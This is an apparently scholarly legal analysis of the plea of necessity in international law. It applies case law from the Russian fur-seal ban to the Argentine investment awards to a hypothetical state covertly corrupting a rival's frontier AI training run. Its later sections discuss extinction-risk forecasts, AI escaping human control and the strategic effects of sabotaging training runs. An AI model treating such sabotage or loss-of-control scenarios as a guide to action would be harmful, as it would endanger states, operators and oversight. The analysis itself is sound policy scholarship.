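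Governments have often acted first and given their legal reasons later, or not at all. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas where it had no jurisdiction over foreign ships, because it feared that unrestricted hunting would wipe out a population of fur seals. Its foreign minister told the British ambassador that the approaching hunting season made provisional measures an "absolute necessity". He described them as precautionary and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement. The two governments reached a provisional arrangement that year, and no tribunal ruled on the ban.

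The Commission counts the Russian ban as a precedent for invoking necessity to protect the environment. Sloane warns that such precedents often rest on an official's use of the word "necessity", which may not have been a legal claim. Russia's letter at least contains the main elements of a legal claim, since Russia identified the danger, explained the urgency and presented the ban as temporary.

Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is the example that best fits Article 25, although Britain never pleaded necessity. The Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the government bombed the wreck to burn what was left. It stressed the extreme danger and its earlier efforts, but offered no legal justification. No state protested, and governments later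 concluded a convention on such accidents.

Nobody objected because the oil was already visibly leaking and the ship was a wreck. The lack of objection is good evidence that states will tolerate a breach in an obvious emergency, but weaker evidence that they thought the law permitted it.

Canada met much more resistance in March 1995, when its officials boarded and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas. Canada believed that overfishing threatened Grand Banks stocks with extinction and that the regional fisheries organisation had failed to protect them. It said it had to arrest the ship to stop Spanish crews overfishing Greenland halibut. Spain replied that the arrest violated the founding convention of the organisation, to which Canada belonged, and the European Community protested that nothing could justify it.

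Canada released the ship and agreed to stop applying the disputed regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, while both sides kept their legal positions. Spain had sued, but in 1998 the International Court of Justice decided that it had no jurisdiction. To rule on necessity, a court would have had to decide whether a slow or ineffective organisation still counts as another way to protect the fish. The commentary names regional fisheries agencies as an alternative, which suggests that Canada would have struggled to establish necessity.

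In 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over their bombing campaign during the Kosovo conflict. At a hearing that May, Belgium argued that the campaign was a lawful humanitarian intervention and that, even if it was not, necessity excused it because the bombing protected values more important than the rule it broke. Yugoslavia denied that any right of humanitarian intervention existed, and the other NATO governments mostly avoided pleading necessity. In 2000, the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected humanitarian intervention outright.

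Belgium pleaded necessity in defense of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the argument. The court refused to order an end to the bombing and dismissed the case in 2004, both times for lack of jurisdiction. The International Law Commission stated in 2001 that Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility does not cover whether states may use force for humanitarian purposes without the Security Council's approval. Belgium had also pleaded necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960. The Security Council discussed that operation but did not examine the plea itself.

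### A danger that has to be certain

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia. In 1989 it stopped work on its share, saying that the project endangered the river's ecology and Budapest's drinking water. Both parties accepted the Commission's draft as the right test for necessity, and the court confirmed that the draft reflected customary international law.

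The court accepted that protecting the natural environment could be an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary had not proved the necessary peril. The upstream dangers Hungary feared were mostly long-term and uncertain, and the evidence available in 1989 did not establish them well enough. Downstream, Hungary worried that riverbed erosion would damage the wells that supplied Budapest. The court thought Hungary could have put gravel back into the river or treated river water for drinking, even though treatment would have cost more. Negotiations under way at the time might also have changed the project or extended its deadlines.

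Hungary had also helped to bring about the situation. It had signed the treaty knowing that the project would affect the environment, and in February 1989 it had agreed to speed up the work. Three months later it suspended construction at Nagymaros. The court therefore held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the other conditions.

The court's most important point for future cases is that a distant peril can still be "imminent" if the state establishes, when it acts, that the peril is no less "certain and inevitable" for being distant. This helps a state that faces a slow disaster, such as a reservoir that will definitely poison a city's water in 20 years, much more than it helps a state that faces a disaster that may never happen, however terrible it would be.

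This passage is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that some uncertainty need not defeat the plea. One way to do so is to require firm proof that the danger exists but allow doubt about its exact date or extent. Neither the court nor the Commission gave a minimum probability or said whether the required probability falls as the possible harm rises.

### Customs revenue and a security barrier

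Two years later the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected a much weaker plea. The *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had sold fuel to fishing boats off Guinea. Guinea arrested the ship for violating customs laws that Guinea applied in its exclusive economic zone, the area of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Guinea said untaxed fuel sales were costing it badly needed revenue.

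The tribunal assumed in Guinea's favour that tax revenue might be an essential interest, but it found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril. It added that Guinea did not have to extend its customs laws into that zone to protect the revenue. The plea failed on both of these conditions, and Guinea had to pay about $2.1 million in compensation.

In its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice acknowledged that Israel faced deadly attacks on its civilians and had a right and a duty to protect them. But it was not convinced that building the barrier along the chosen route, much of which ran through occupied territory, was the only way to do so. Because the court considered the route as well as the need for protection, a state may have to justify the particular way it breaks a rule even when it clearly has to act.

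The court also asked, without deciding, whether Israel could use the general plea for treaties that already contained their own exceptions. Judge Thomas Buergenthal, who dissented, thought the court did not have enough facts about Israel's security needs to reach its conclusions. His criticism is reasonable, since the court dealt with necessity in a few sentences. But a state that pleads necessity has to make its own case, and Israel had confined its written statement to whether the court should answer the question put to it.

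### One crisis and several answers

Most of the recent law on necessity comes from claims against Argentina. In the 1990s Argentina kept the peso equal to the dollar and sold its gas companies to investors, promising that the companies could calculate their charges in dollars. The economy collapsed in late 2001. In January 2002 the government ended the link to the dollar and converted the charges to pesos at the old rate. The peso then lost about two-thirds of its value. American investors claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States.

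Argentina relied on Article 25 and on Article XI of the treaty. Under Article XI, the treaty did not prevent either country from taking measures necessary to maintain public order or protect its essential security interests.

In CMS Gas (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because it found parts of the test "partially present", but not all of them. Argentina had other options, and its own policies since the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal said that if it applied the conditions loosely, any state could use necessity to escape its obligations. It ordered Argentina to pay $133.2 million, although it said the crisis was relevant to the amount.

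The Enron and Sempra tribunals reached much the same conclusions in 2007. The Sempra tribunal agreed that the crisis was severe but did not think it had endangered the state's existence. This standard was close to the older test that Sloane describes, and stricter than the one the International Court of Justice applied in 1997. Both tribunals also read Article XI as requiring Argentina to meet the conditions of Article 25. The Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired all three tribunals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

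The LG&E tribunal (2006) instead excused Argentina for any breaches between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003. It held that economic interests can be essential, and that Argentina needed a broad response to the crisis that covered the gas companies' charges. It also found that the investors had failed to prove that Argentina contributed to the crisis. Argentina owed nothing for losses during the emergency, but had to obey the treaty again once conditions were stable.

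Two of the LG&E arbitrators also sat on tribunals that reached the opposite result about the same crisis. Francisco Rezek sat in CMS, which was decided before LG&E, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat in Enron, which was decided soon after. The disagreement therefore came less from the facts than from how each tribunal read "only way" and assigned the burden of proof. Even LG&E is a limited precedent for the general plea, because the tribunal relied mainly on Article XI and said that its analysis of Article 25 would not have established the defence alone.

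In Continental Casualty (2008), the treaty clause was decisive. An American insurer claimed that Argentina's emergency measures had ruined the investments of its Argentine subsidiary. The tribunal held that a measure covered by the clause, Article XI, does not breach the treaty, so the state does not need an excuse. It interpreted "necessary" using a test from world trade law, based on how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether the state had a reasonable alternative. This test is easier to satisfy than the "only way" requirement. Argentina won on nearly everything and had to pay only $2.8 million, for a restructuring of government debt that came after the worst of the crisis.

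Investors and states cannot appeal these awards, but a committee of three can annul one for a few serious faults, such as failing to apply the right law. The CMS committee found in 2007 that the tribunal had made obvious errors by treating Article XI and Article 25 as the same test. It left the decision on necessity in place because correcting legal errors was not its job. In 2010 another committee annulled the entire Sempra award because it found that the tribunal had never really applied Article XI.

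A month later the Enron committee annulled that tribunal's findings on necessity and its award of damages. The tribunal had accepted an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, but had not decided what "only way" means in law. The committee asked, for example, whether an alternative counts if it would be less effective or would breach a different obligation, and how much discretion a government has to judge its options during a crisis. It criticised the tribunal's treatment of Argentina's contribution to the crisis on similar grounds. The committee did not answer these questions, and no committee ruled that Argentina had satisfied Article 25.

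Later tribunals continued to disagree. In 2016 the Urbaser tribunal was more sympathetic to Argentina, but in 2018 the Unión Fenosa tribunal rejected Egypt's plea over gas that Egypt had diverted to domestic users. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted a new debate about whether governments could plead necessity for emergency measures, but the decisions from 1997 to 2010 remain the main authorities.

### Which conditions defeat the plea

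| Dispute | Claimed peril | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1893 | Extinction of a seal population | Provisional agreement, no ruling | Negotiation |
| Russian Indemnity, 1912 | Financial collapse | Rejected | No threat to the state's existence; loans available |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Oil on the English coast | No protest, no ruling | Visible danger; other methods had failed |
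| *Estai*, 1995 | Collapse of fish stocks | Settlement, no ruling | Court lacked jurisdiction |
| Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, 1997 | Damage to the Danube and to drinking water | Rejected | Uncertain peril; alternatives; own contribution |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Humanitarian catastrophe | No ruling on the plea | Court lacked jurisdiction |
| *Saiga*, 1999 | Loss of customs revenue | Rejected | No proven peril; alternatives |
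| West Bank barrier, 2004 | Attacks on civilians | Rejected in an advisory opinion | Route not shown to be the only way |
| CMS, 2005 | Argentina's economic collapse | Rejected; award largely survived | Alternatives; own contribution |
| LG&E, 2006 | The same | Accepted for nearly 17 months | Treaty clause, with support from Article 25 |
| Enron, 2007 | The same | Rejected; ruling annulled in 2010 | Alternatives; own contribution |
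| Sempra, 2007 | The same | Rejected; award annulled in 2010 | No threat to the state's existence; own contribution |
| Continental Casualty, 2008 | The same | Mostly accepted | Treaty clause alone |

Pleas of necessity fail most often because the state had another way to protect itself. Judges like this ground because they can accept that the danger was real and still reject the plea. In the Argentine cases, the state's own contribution to the crisis hurt its plea almost as much. Such a contribution is hard to avoid when a crisis has built up over years of government policy. Tribunals have said much less about how to weigh one state's essential interest against another's, because most pleas fail before that question arises.

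None of these disputes involved a covert operation, and no international court appears to have excused one on grounds of necessity. The nearest example is the sinking of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents secretly bombed in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer. France first denied involvement, then admitted it. It did not plead necessity for the bombing, and after a ruling by the UN Secretary-General it apologised to New Zealand and paid $7 million.

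France also agreed to confine two of the agents to a Pacific atoll for three years, but took both home early. When New Zealand objected, France pleaded force majeure and distress. The arbitrators decided in 1990 that a medical emergency might have excused removing one agent, but that France had no excuse for failing to return him afterwards or for removing the other. They also called the Commission's draft article on necessity "controversial". The International Court of Justice endorsed the article in 1997, so that doubt now carries little weight. But the arbitration gives no support to a government trying to excuse secret sabotage.

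Hungary's plea in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* is the decided plea that most resembles State A's, although the *Rainbow Warrior* bombing resembles A's plan in method. Hungary feared serious and possibly permanent harm from a technical project, experts disagreed about the risk, and Hungary had worked on the project itself before deciding it was too dangerous. Its plea failed even though it acted openly and stopped only its own construction work, without damaging anything in Czechoslovakia.

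## Testing the plea of necessity on a rival's training run

To plead necessity, State A would not have to show that State B had broken a rule or prove who was responsible for the danger, as it would under the law of countermeasures. A could plead necessity against both B and State C, the host state, if it met every condition in Article 25, even if B had supervised the laboratory with great care and C knew nothing about its tenant's work.

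### Why the plea appeals to government lawyers

Louise Arimatsu, of the London School of Economics, and Schmitt, who led the Tallinn Manual project, argue in *The Plea of Necessity* (2021) that governments have overlooked a useful legal basis for responding to cyberattacks. They point out that self-defence requires an armed attack and countermeasures require an unlawful act by a state, whereas necessity depends only on the threat. If hackers attack a country from the territory of a neighbour that cannot stop them, the neighbour has done nothing wrong, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it. Necessity might still excuse the victim for disabling the hackers' computers there. The plea could also help a victim that knows which state is attacking but is not sure the attack breaks international law, for example because it causes repeated short power cuts but no damage.

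The power-cut example is close to A's position, since A knows exactly who is training the model but has trouble finding a rule that the training breaks. However, Arimatsu and Schmitt have in mind a state facing a current or imminent attack. The laboratory is not attacking A or about to do so, so A would have to stretch an argument for stopping attacks to cover stopping research.

Several governments accept that the plea applies in cyberspace, and CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects their statements. Germany and the Netherlands would let a state act before it knows who is behind the danger, though Germany expects it to keep trying to find out. Norway says a state may under certain conditions disrupt an unlawful operation that uses a third country's infrastructure, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. It also says the peril does not have to be a cyber operation, which helps A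 because a training run is not one. Japan says only that a state may invoke necessity if it satisfies Article 25. Switzerland says the narrow exceptions in the law of state responsibility may apply to cyber operations, and Sweden warns that necessity will rarely be available. None of them discusses a danger from another country's research.

Schaller worries that governments will use the plea as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks. Cyber incidents happen quickly and are hard to trace, and the targeted state may be innocent, so he thinks frequent use of the plea could escalate conflicts. His warning applies strongly to A, because the sabotage would give it an advantage over a competitor even if the model were harmless.

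### What A would be protecting

A's best argument is that it is protecting its people's lives. Germany says that protecting citizens from serious physical harm is an essential interest of every state, and human survival obviously qualifies. A could also argue that it is protecting its independence. Schaller suggests that a state's territorial integrity, political independence and constitutional order might all be essential interests, and a rival with sole control of superintelligence could threaten each of them.

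A technological lead is a much more doubtful essential interest. A could argue that its lead supports its economy and national security, both of which Arimatsu and Schmitt regard as essential. But they also say that a state has to justify its claim by an objective standard, and that whether an interest is essential depends on the state's circumstances. For instance, a major port may be essential to a country that imports most of its food by sea, but not to one that brings in its food by road. A would therefore have to show what it would lose by coming second. Most countries have never led the world in AI, and they still govern and defend themselves.

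A's own project makes it harder to identify the interest at stake. If A is willing to train the same model itself, it can hardly claim that nobody could control it. A would have to rely instead on its fear of what B would do with the model, which is a weaker basis for the plea because it depends on predicting another government's decisions.

### A danger between 1% and 20%

The peril must be grave and imminent. To test this, a court would need to assess separately how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen.

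A has no difficulty with the first of these. The Tallinn Manual describes a peril as grave if it would destroy an essential interest or leave it largely dysfunctional, and human extinction would do that to every interest a state has. A could also multiply the harm by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 20% chance means 1.6 billion. By this measure, even the lowest estimate from A's experts implies a danger worse than most wars.

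The law has not adopted this kind of calculation. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that the harm must be objectively likely or already under way, and Schaller defines a peril as harm that is likely unless somebody prevents it. A 20% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, let alone a 1% chance. The Dutch government says that the damage must be imminent and objectively verifiable. Germany applies a sliding scale, under which the threatened harm can be less grave if the interest is more important to the basic functioning of the state. But that relaxes the severity requirement, which A already meets, and leaves open whether a lower probability would be enough.

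A could reply that a peril is itself a risk. If engineers find that a dam has a 20% chance of bursting this month, the town below it is in peril now, whether or not the dam eventually bursts. This is probably A's best argument, and a court might accept it if the 20% were well founded. But engineers can base their figure on measurements and the record of similar dams, while A's experts rely mostly on judgment. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the AI industry's extinction probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a fair criticism of their precision, but it does not show that the risk is small, because there could never be a record of past human extinctions. Since A has to prove the peril, however, the lack of data hurts A more than B.

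Published forecasts vary even more than those of A's experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high figures. Before the paper's event at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, though people who attend a talk on extinction are not a random sample.

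In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Because the question specified dates, their estimates are more useful for judging how near the danger is than estimates without a time limit.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
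|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts thought the risk by 2030 was 35 times higher than the superforecasters did. A could not easily persuade a judge to trust one group over the other, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Individual answers varied far more than the group figures. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from practically zero to 37%.

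Both groups placed most of the danger decades away. Even the experts' estimate of 0.35%, which covers all AI development up to 2030, is lower than A's smallest estimate for this one run. But the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and some recent warnings are much more urgent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that its panel thinks a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050.

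A could cite these as evidence that serious people are worried, but they would not establish that this run is dangerous. Christiano gave no figure in that warning, and the panel was forecasting 24 years of AI development worldwide.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Models have improved quickly since that survey, which favours the earlier dates. But a model that can do a day's programming is still well short of one that can overpower a state, and forecasts of superintelligence are much less precise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting it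 early, put the 10th and 90th percentiles of his forecast at 2027 and 2195.

A could not establish imminence just by showing that the run will finish within 90 days. The laboratory would still have to test the model and decide whether to release it, and the harm A fears might come only after the model has helped to design several successors. Under the Danube judgment, a distant peril is imminent only if it is "certain and inevitable". A training run with a 1% to 20% chance of disaster would not meet that standard even on the day before it finished, though an asteroid on a calculated collision course could meet it years before impact.

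### The last chance to act

A has a better argument about timing. During the run, the unfinished model is in one data centre. Once the run ends, the laboratory has a file it can copy and move, and A may never again be able to stop the model. If A has to wait until disaster is certain, it will be too late to prevent it.

Arimatsu and Schmitt say that a state with reliable intelligence about a seriously harmful cyber operation may be entitled to act, however far off the harm is, if it reasonably believes this is its last chance to prevent the harm. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a peril is imminent when the last window of opportunity to prevent it is about to close.

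However, this argument relaxes only the requirement that the harm be near. The Tallinn experts' example was a hostile group that, according to reliable intelligence, was going to launch an attack. In the law of self-defence, Schmitt combines the same reasoning with a very high expectation that the attack will come. A 1% chance of catastrophe does not rise because the window to act is about to close.

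This is also probably not A's last window to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, and during that time a laboratory would presumably still need large data centres. A would have further chances to act, with better evidence of what the model could do. Its claim that this is the last chance also carries little weight if it would say the same about the next run.

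Schaller questions whether the last-window test is part of the customary law of necessity at all. He thinks the test makes the plea especially easy to abuse, since a state can nearly always say that it would have lost the chance to act if it had waited. He adds that the further away the harm is, the harder it is to show that the harm is likely and that acting early is the only way to prevent it.

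Schaller also reports the legal scholar Caroline Foster's suggestion that imminence be read more generously when the doubt is scientific than when the harm depends on what a person decides to do next. Whether a new model would escape human control is largely a scientific question, while whether B's government would use it to dominate A depends on what that government decides. On that reading, A would do better to plead the danger of losing control. But Schaller warns against extending the generous reading to cyber incidents, because doubtful cases are common there and the risk of escalation is high. Loss of control also depends partly on the laboratory's choices, since it can test the model and decline to release it.

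### Whether A has another way

Sabotage must be the only way to protect A's interest. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, explains that a state must have had only two effective choices, suffering the harm or breaking a rule.

A can make a serious case that its alternatives are poor. No treaty lets it inspect the laboratory, and B may refuse to talk. The laboratory already has its chips, so export controls would mainly slow the next run. Better defences could protect A's power grid and hospitals from an attacker using the model, but they might not work against an uncontrolled superintelligence.

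Still, A would have to try the options that might work, most obviously asking C for help. C controls the territory and may be able, under its own law, to inspect the data centre or order the run to stop. Arimatsu and Schmitt say a victim cannot act on its own against hackers if the state they operate from is willing and able to stop them. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would also expect a threatened state to accept lawful help from others. Lahmann thinks the threatened state should normally notify the territorial state before intruding, unless that would be futile or counterproductive.

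A might object that C, if told, would warn the laboratory. That is a good reason not to tell C when the targets are hackers, who can disappear within minutes. But the laboratory cannot quickly hide a run that uses 60,000 chips, and if the warning made it stop training, A would have what it wanted.

Negotiating with B is slower, but A could start from existing proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would allow its members to act against a state developing superintelligence. Even this treaty would reserve military action for cases where all other diplomacy has failed. Covertly corrupting a training run is much milder than an airstrike, but A has no treaty behind it, so a court would expect A to have tried diplomacy too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and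 catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This supports A's concern, but it also suggests that some of the people doing the work would support an offer by both sides to slow down.

Lahmann offers A some protection from being judged in hindsight. He recommends that states prepare emergency plans that begin with defensive steps and become more intrusive only if those fail. If a state followed such a plan openly, he would give it the benefit of the doubt even if a later investigation found that a milder measure would have worked. A could use this if it had a record of requests to B and C, refusals and failed defences, which it would lack if it went straight to the laboratory's network.

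A could also borrow an argument from Argentina's financial crisis. Lahmann cites Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, who argue that a complex crisis needs several measures at once and that no single one can be the "only" way. A might say that sabotage was part of a package that included talks and export controls. Lahmann accepts the point for economic crises but doubts that it fits cyber incidents, which usually have a single identifiable source.

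If A says the danger comes from this particular run, the strict test applies and A has to explain why nobody could have stopped the run lawfully. The package argument is stronger if A says instead that the danger comes from the AI race as a whole, but sabotaging one laboratory's work does little to end a race in which A is also competing.

### Whether a delay safeguards anything

A measure that does not protect the interest cannot be the only way to protect it. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that some prospect of success is not enough, though success need not be certain. They would ask what a reasonable state would have done.

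Published modelling estimates how much delay even an extreme measure, missile strikes on AI infrastructure, might cause if the target keeps racing afterwards. In the model, destroying as much as 90% of a country's existing computing power had little effect on the overall timetable, because the country added more new computing power each year than the year before. It could also give its surviving chips to its leading laboratory and get more out of them with better algorithms. Strikes on chip factories, or repeated strikes on new data centres, caused longer delays, but an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years in any scenario.

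These results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress, so the exact figures are unreliable. The timing problem they reveal depends less on those forecasts. Attacks work best early, before a country has built up a large stock of chips, but that is also when there is least evidence that its AI is dangerous. By the time A could prove a grave and imminent peril, sabotage would achieve less.

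A's silent corruption would delay the laboratory by 30 days, which could matter if A had a use for the time. Suppose that on day 60 of the run, A and B are close to agreeing on inspections, and that inspectors could start work on day 105. Without interference, the run finishes on day 90. If A corrupts the run from day 60 and the engineers discover this on day 90, they go back to the day-60 copy and finish on day 120, so the inspectors arrive in time. A ten-day stoppage would be too short, because the run would finish on day 100.

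This is the best version of A's case, but it depends on B being ready to accept inspectors. A government that will let inspectors in might also agree to pause the run for 15 days, and A would have to ask before resorting to sabotage. If B discovered the sabotage, it might call off the inspections. If no inspections or other safeguards are coming, the laboratory finishes the same, equally dangerous model on day 120.

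Sabotage could even increase the danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can move its training to another facility, and a government that has caught a saboteur has good reason to choose a secret one under military control. Outsiders would then know less about the model, and its developers might care more about winning than about testing. Barnett and Scher think that a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects would probably be safer than an open race, but that somebody could still build a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A could therefore argue that repeated sabotage reduces the risk somewhat, but that would not show that one operation safeguards anything.

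### The interests of B and of the world

Even if sabotage were the only way to avert the danger, it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states whose rights A breaches, or of the international community. The Commission treated this as a weighing of interests, but Arimatsu and Schmitt think the plea fails once the response seriously impairs another state's essential interest, even if the danger to A is far greater. Schaller doubts that customary law contains the condition, because he finds little state practice behind it, but a court applying Article 25 would probably still apply it, since it is one of the two conditions in the article's first paragraph.

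On any of these readings, A can say that delaying a private company's model by a month does not seriously harm B. The laboratory loses $86.4 million, which B's economy can absorb, and it still gets its model. That loss is negligible compared with the survival of humanity.

B would first point to A's own project. If the two projects are level, a month's delay to B's could let A finish first. If A is right that sole control of such a model could let one state dominate the others, A has exposed B to the danger it wanted to avoid itself. A could meet this objection by pausing its own project for as long as it held up B's. Otherwise it would have to argue that the model matters enough to justify sabotage but not enough for the delay to hurt B, which would be hard to defend.

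The world also has interests on both sides. Everyone benefits if A prevents a catastrophe, but everyone also has an interest in states not attacking one another's computers on the strength of disputed forecasts, and in avoiding the war that might follow. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Corrupting one training run would fall far below that level of damage, but a nuclear-armed rival that thought its survival depended on the model might disagree. C's interests must be considered separately, because C and the data centre's other customers have no part in the rivalry.

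### A's own part in the danger

A cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Its lawyers would say that A did not start or finance the laboratory's run or make the laboratory's engineers careless, and that running a similar project at home does not make another project dangerous. They could add that a state should lose the plea only if it was at fault, for example through negligence. Lahmann reports that Paddeu and Waibel favour requiring fault, that the Commission's commentary does not mention such a requirement, and that investment tribunals are divided on it.

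How well this works depends again on which danger A pleads. If the laboratory has ignored a safety problem of its own, A's contribution is probably incidental. If the danger is that both sides are cutting corners to win, A is one of the two causes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to combine support for US companies pursuing AGI with export controls meant to slow China down. Such a policy gives a rival reasons to hurry and to distrust any proposal for restraint. B would find it hard to prove that A's policy had made this particular laboratory rush, but A would still have to address the point because it is the one pleading necessity.

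A may also have helped to equip the laboratory. It could cut off chip supplies, so it has presumably been allowing them through. If it allowed them through after its experts had warned about runs of this size, its position would resemble Hungary's in the Danube case. A could reply that it learned of the danger only recently, which would make the date of the experts' first report important evidence.

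Pausing its own project would help A here too. It would show that A was willing to accept the restraint it wanted to impose on B, although it would not undo what A had already contributed. If A refused to pause, a judge might reasonably doubt that A believed its own warnings.

### Ending the breach and paying for it

Even if a court accepted the plea, Article 27 of the ILC Articles means that necessity would excuse A only while the peril lasted. If the peril eased gradually, A would have to resume respecting C's sovereignty and B's rights to the same extent, and once it ended, A would have to respect them fully. If inspectors found the model safe on day 105, A would have to leave the laboratory's network that day.

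The rule is harder to apply if A fears frontier AI in general. The laboratory will start another run, other laboratories will follow, and A could claim necessity each time. The Commission described the plea as a reason for not performing an obligation "for the time being". A state that kept renewing its excuse would in effect exempt itself from the obligation. A danger that may last for decades calls for a treaty.

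Article 27 also leaves open whether A must pay for material loss. The Commission thought compensation could be a proper condition for relying on the plea, since otherwise a state could pass the cost of protecting itself on to an innocent one. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not have freed it from compensating its partner. The Articles do not say when compensation is due or how much is owed, and the Commission expected the states concerned to agree on this.

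A's compensation would start with the lost computing time. The corruption would cost the laboratory $86.4 million. The ten-day stoppage would cost the laboratory $28.8 million and the data centre's other customers $19.2 million, a total of $48 million. Material loss is narrower than the damage a wrongdoer has to repair, so A might not have to pay for the laboratory's lost lead over its competitors. If the plea failed, A would owe full reparation, and B could try to claim for the lost lead as well. A state that believed it was preventing a 1% chance of human extinction would be unlikely to object to paying $86.4 million, and an early offer to pay would help show that it acted in good faith.

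Schaller would like states to agree on a procedure for cyber emergencies before they need one. His model is the 1969 convention adopted after Britain bombed the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*. It requires a state that takes emergency action against an oil spill at sea to consult the other states affected, notify them of its measures and keep those measures proportionate. It also has rules on compensation and settling disputes. To follow a procedure like that, A would have to tell B and C what it was doing.

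## Harm to host states and cloud customers

State A has a dispute with State B, but the laboratory it would sabotage uses chips in State C, in a building shared with customers from a dozen countries. Governments that have no dispute with A could therefore complain about the sabotage. Many of those complaints would fail, because A can cause another country financial loss without breaching any obligation to it.

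### Why a training run may cross borders

AI developers often rent chips instead of buying them. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Both companies are American, but other arrangements involve several countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that the British company Nscale rents computing power to ByteDance and Tencent, and that Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. A state that interfered with Tencent's work there would be acting on Indonesian territory and disrupting a British company's service.

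Some states host data centres for both sides of the US-China rivalry. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology giants are each investing billions of dollars in huge data centres in Malaysia. If either side sabotaged the other, the sabotage could therefore take place in Malaysia.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious cross-border project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus led by the Emirati firm G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. For comparison, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber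 operations* gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for Amazon and Anthropic's Project Rainier in Indiana, which runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors.

A host state does not lose its rights against A by siding with B, because choosing a supplier breaks no rule of international law. The UAE, for example, keeps those rights even though it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

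Cross-border training may become less common. In December 2026, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported that the three Chinese companies were moving part of their 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives because new American restrictions threatened their supply. If B's laboratory trained its models at home, B would also be the host state, and A would be answerable to one fewer government.

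### Lost money and broken obligations

Even a valid countermeasure against state B would leave state C's rights intact, because the International Law Commission treated countermeasures as an excuse only between the injured state and the wrongdoer.

Arbitrators applied the same principle in 1930 to the sinking of the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship. A German submarine had sunk it in 1915, when Portugal was neutral, while it was carrying mine timber to Britain. Germany said it had added the timber to its list of banned cargo in response to British violations of the law of naval war. The arbitrators held that Germany could take reprisals only against the state that had provoked them. They accepted that lawful reprisals might affect people from an innocent country, but only indirectly and unintentionally, and only if the state taking the reprisals tried to limit those effects.

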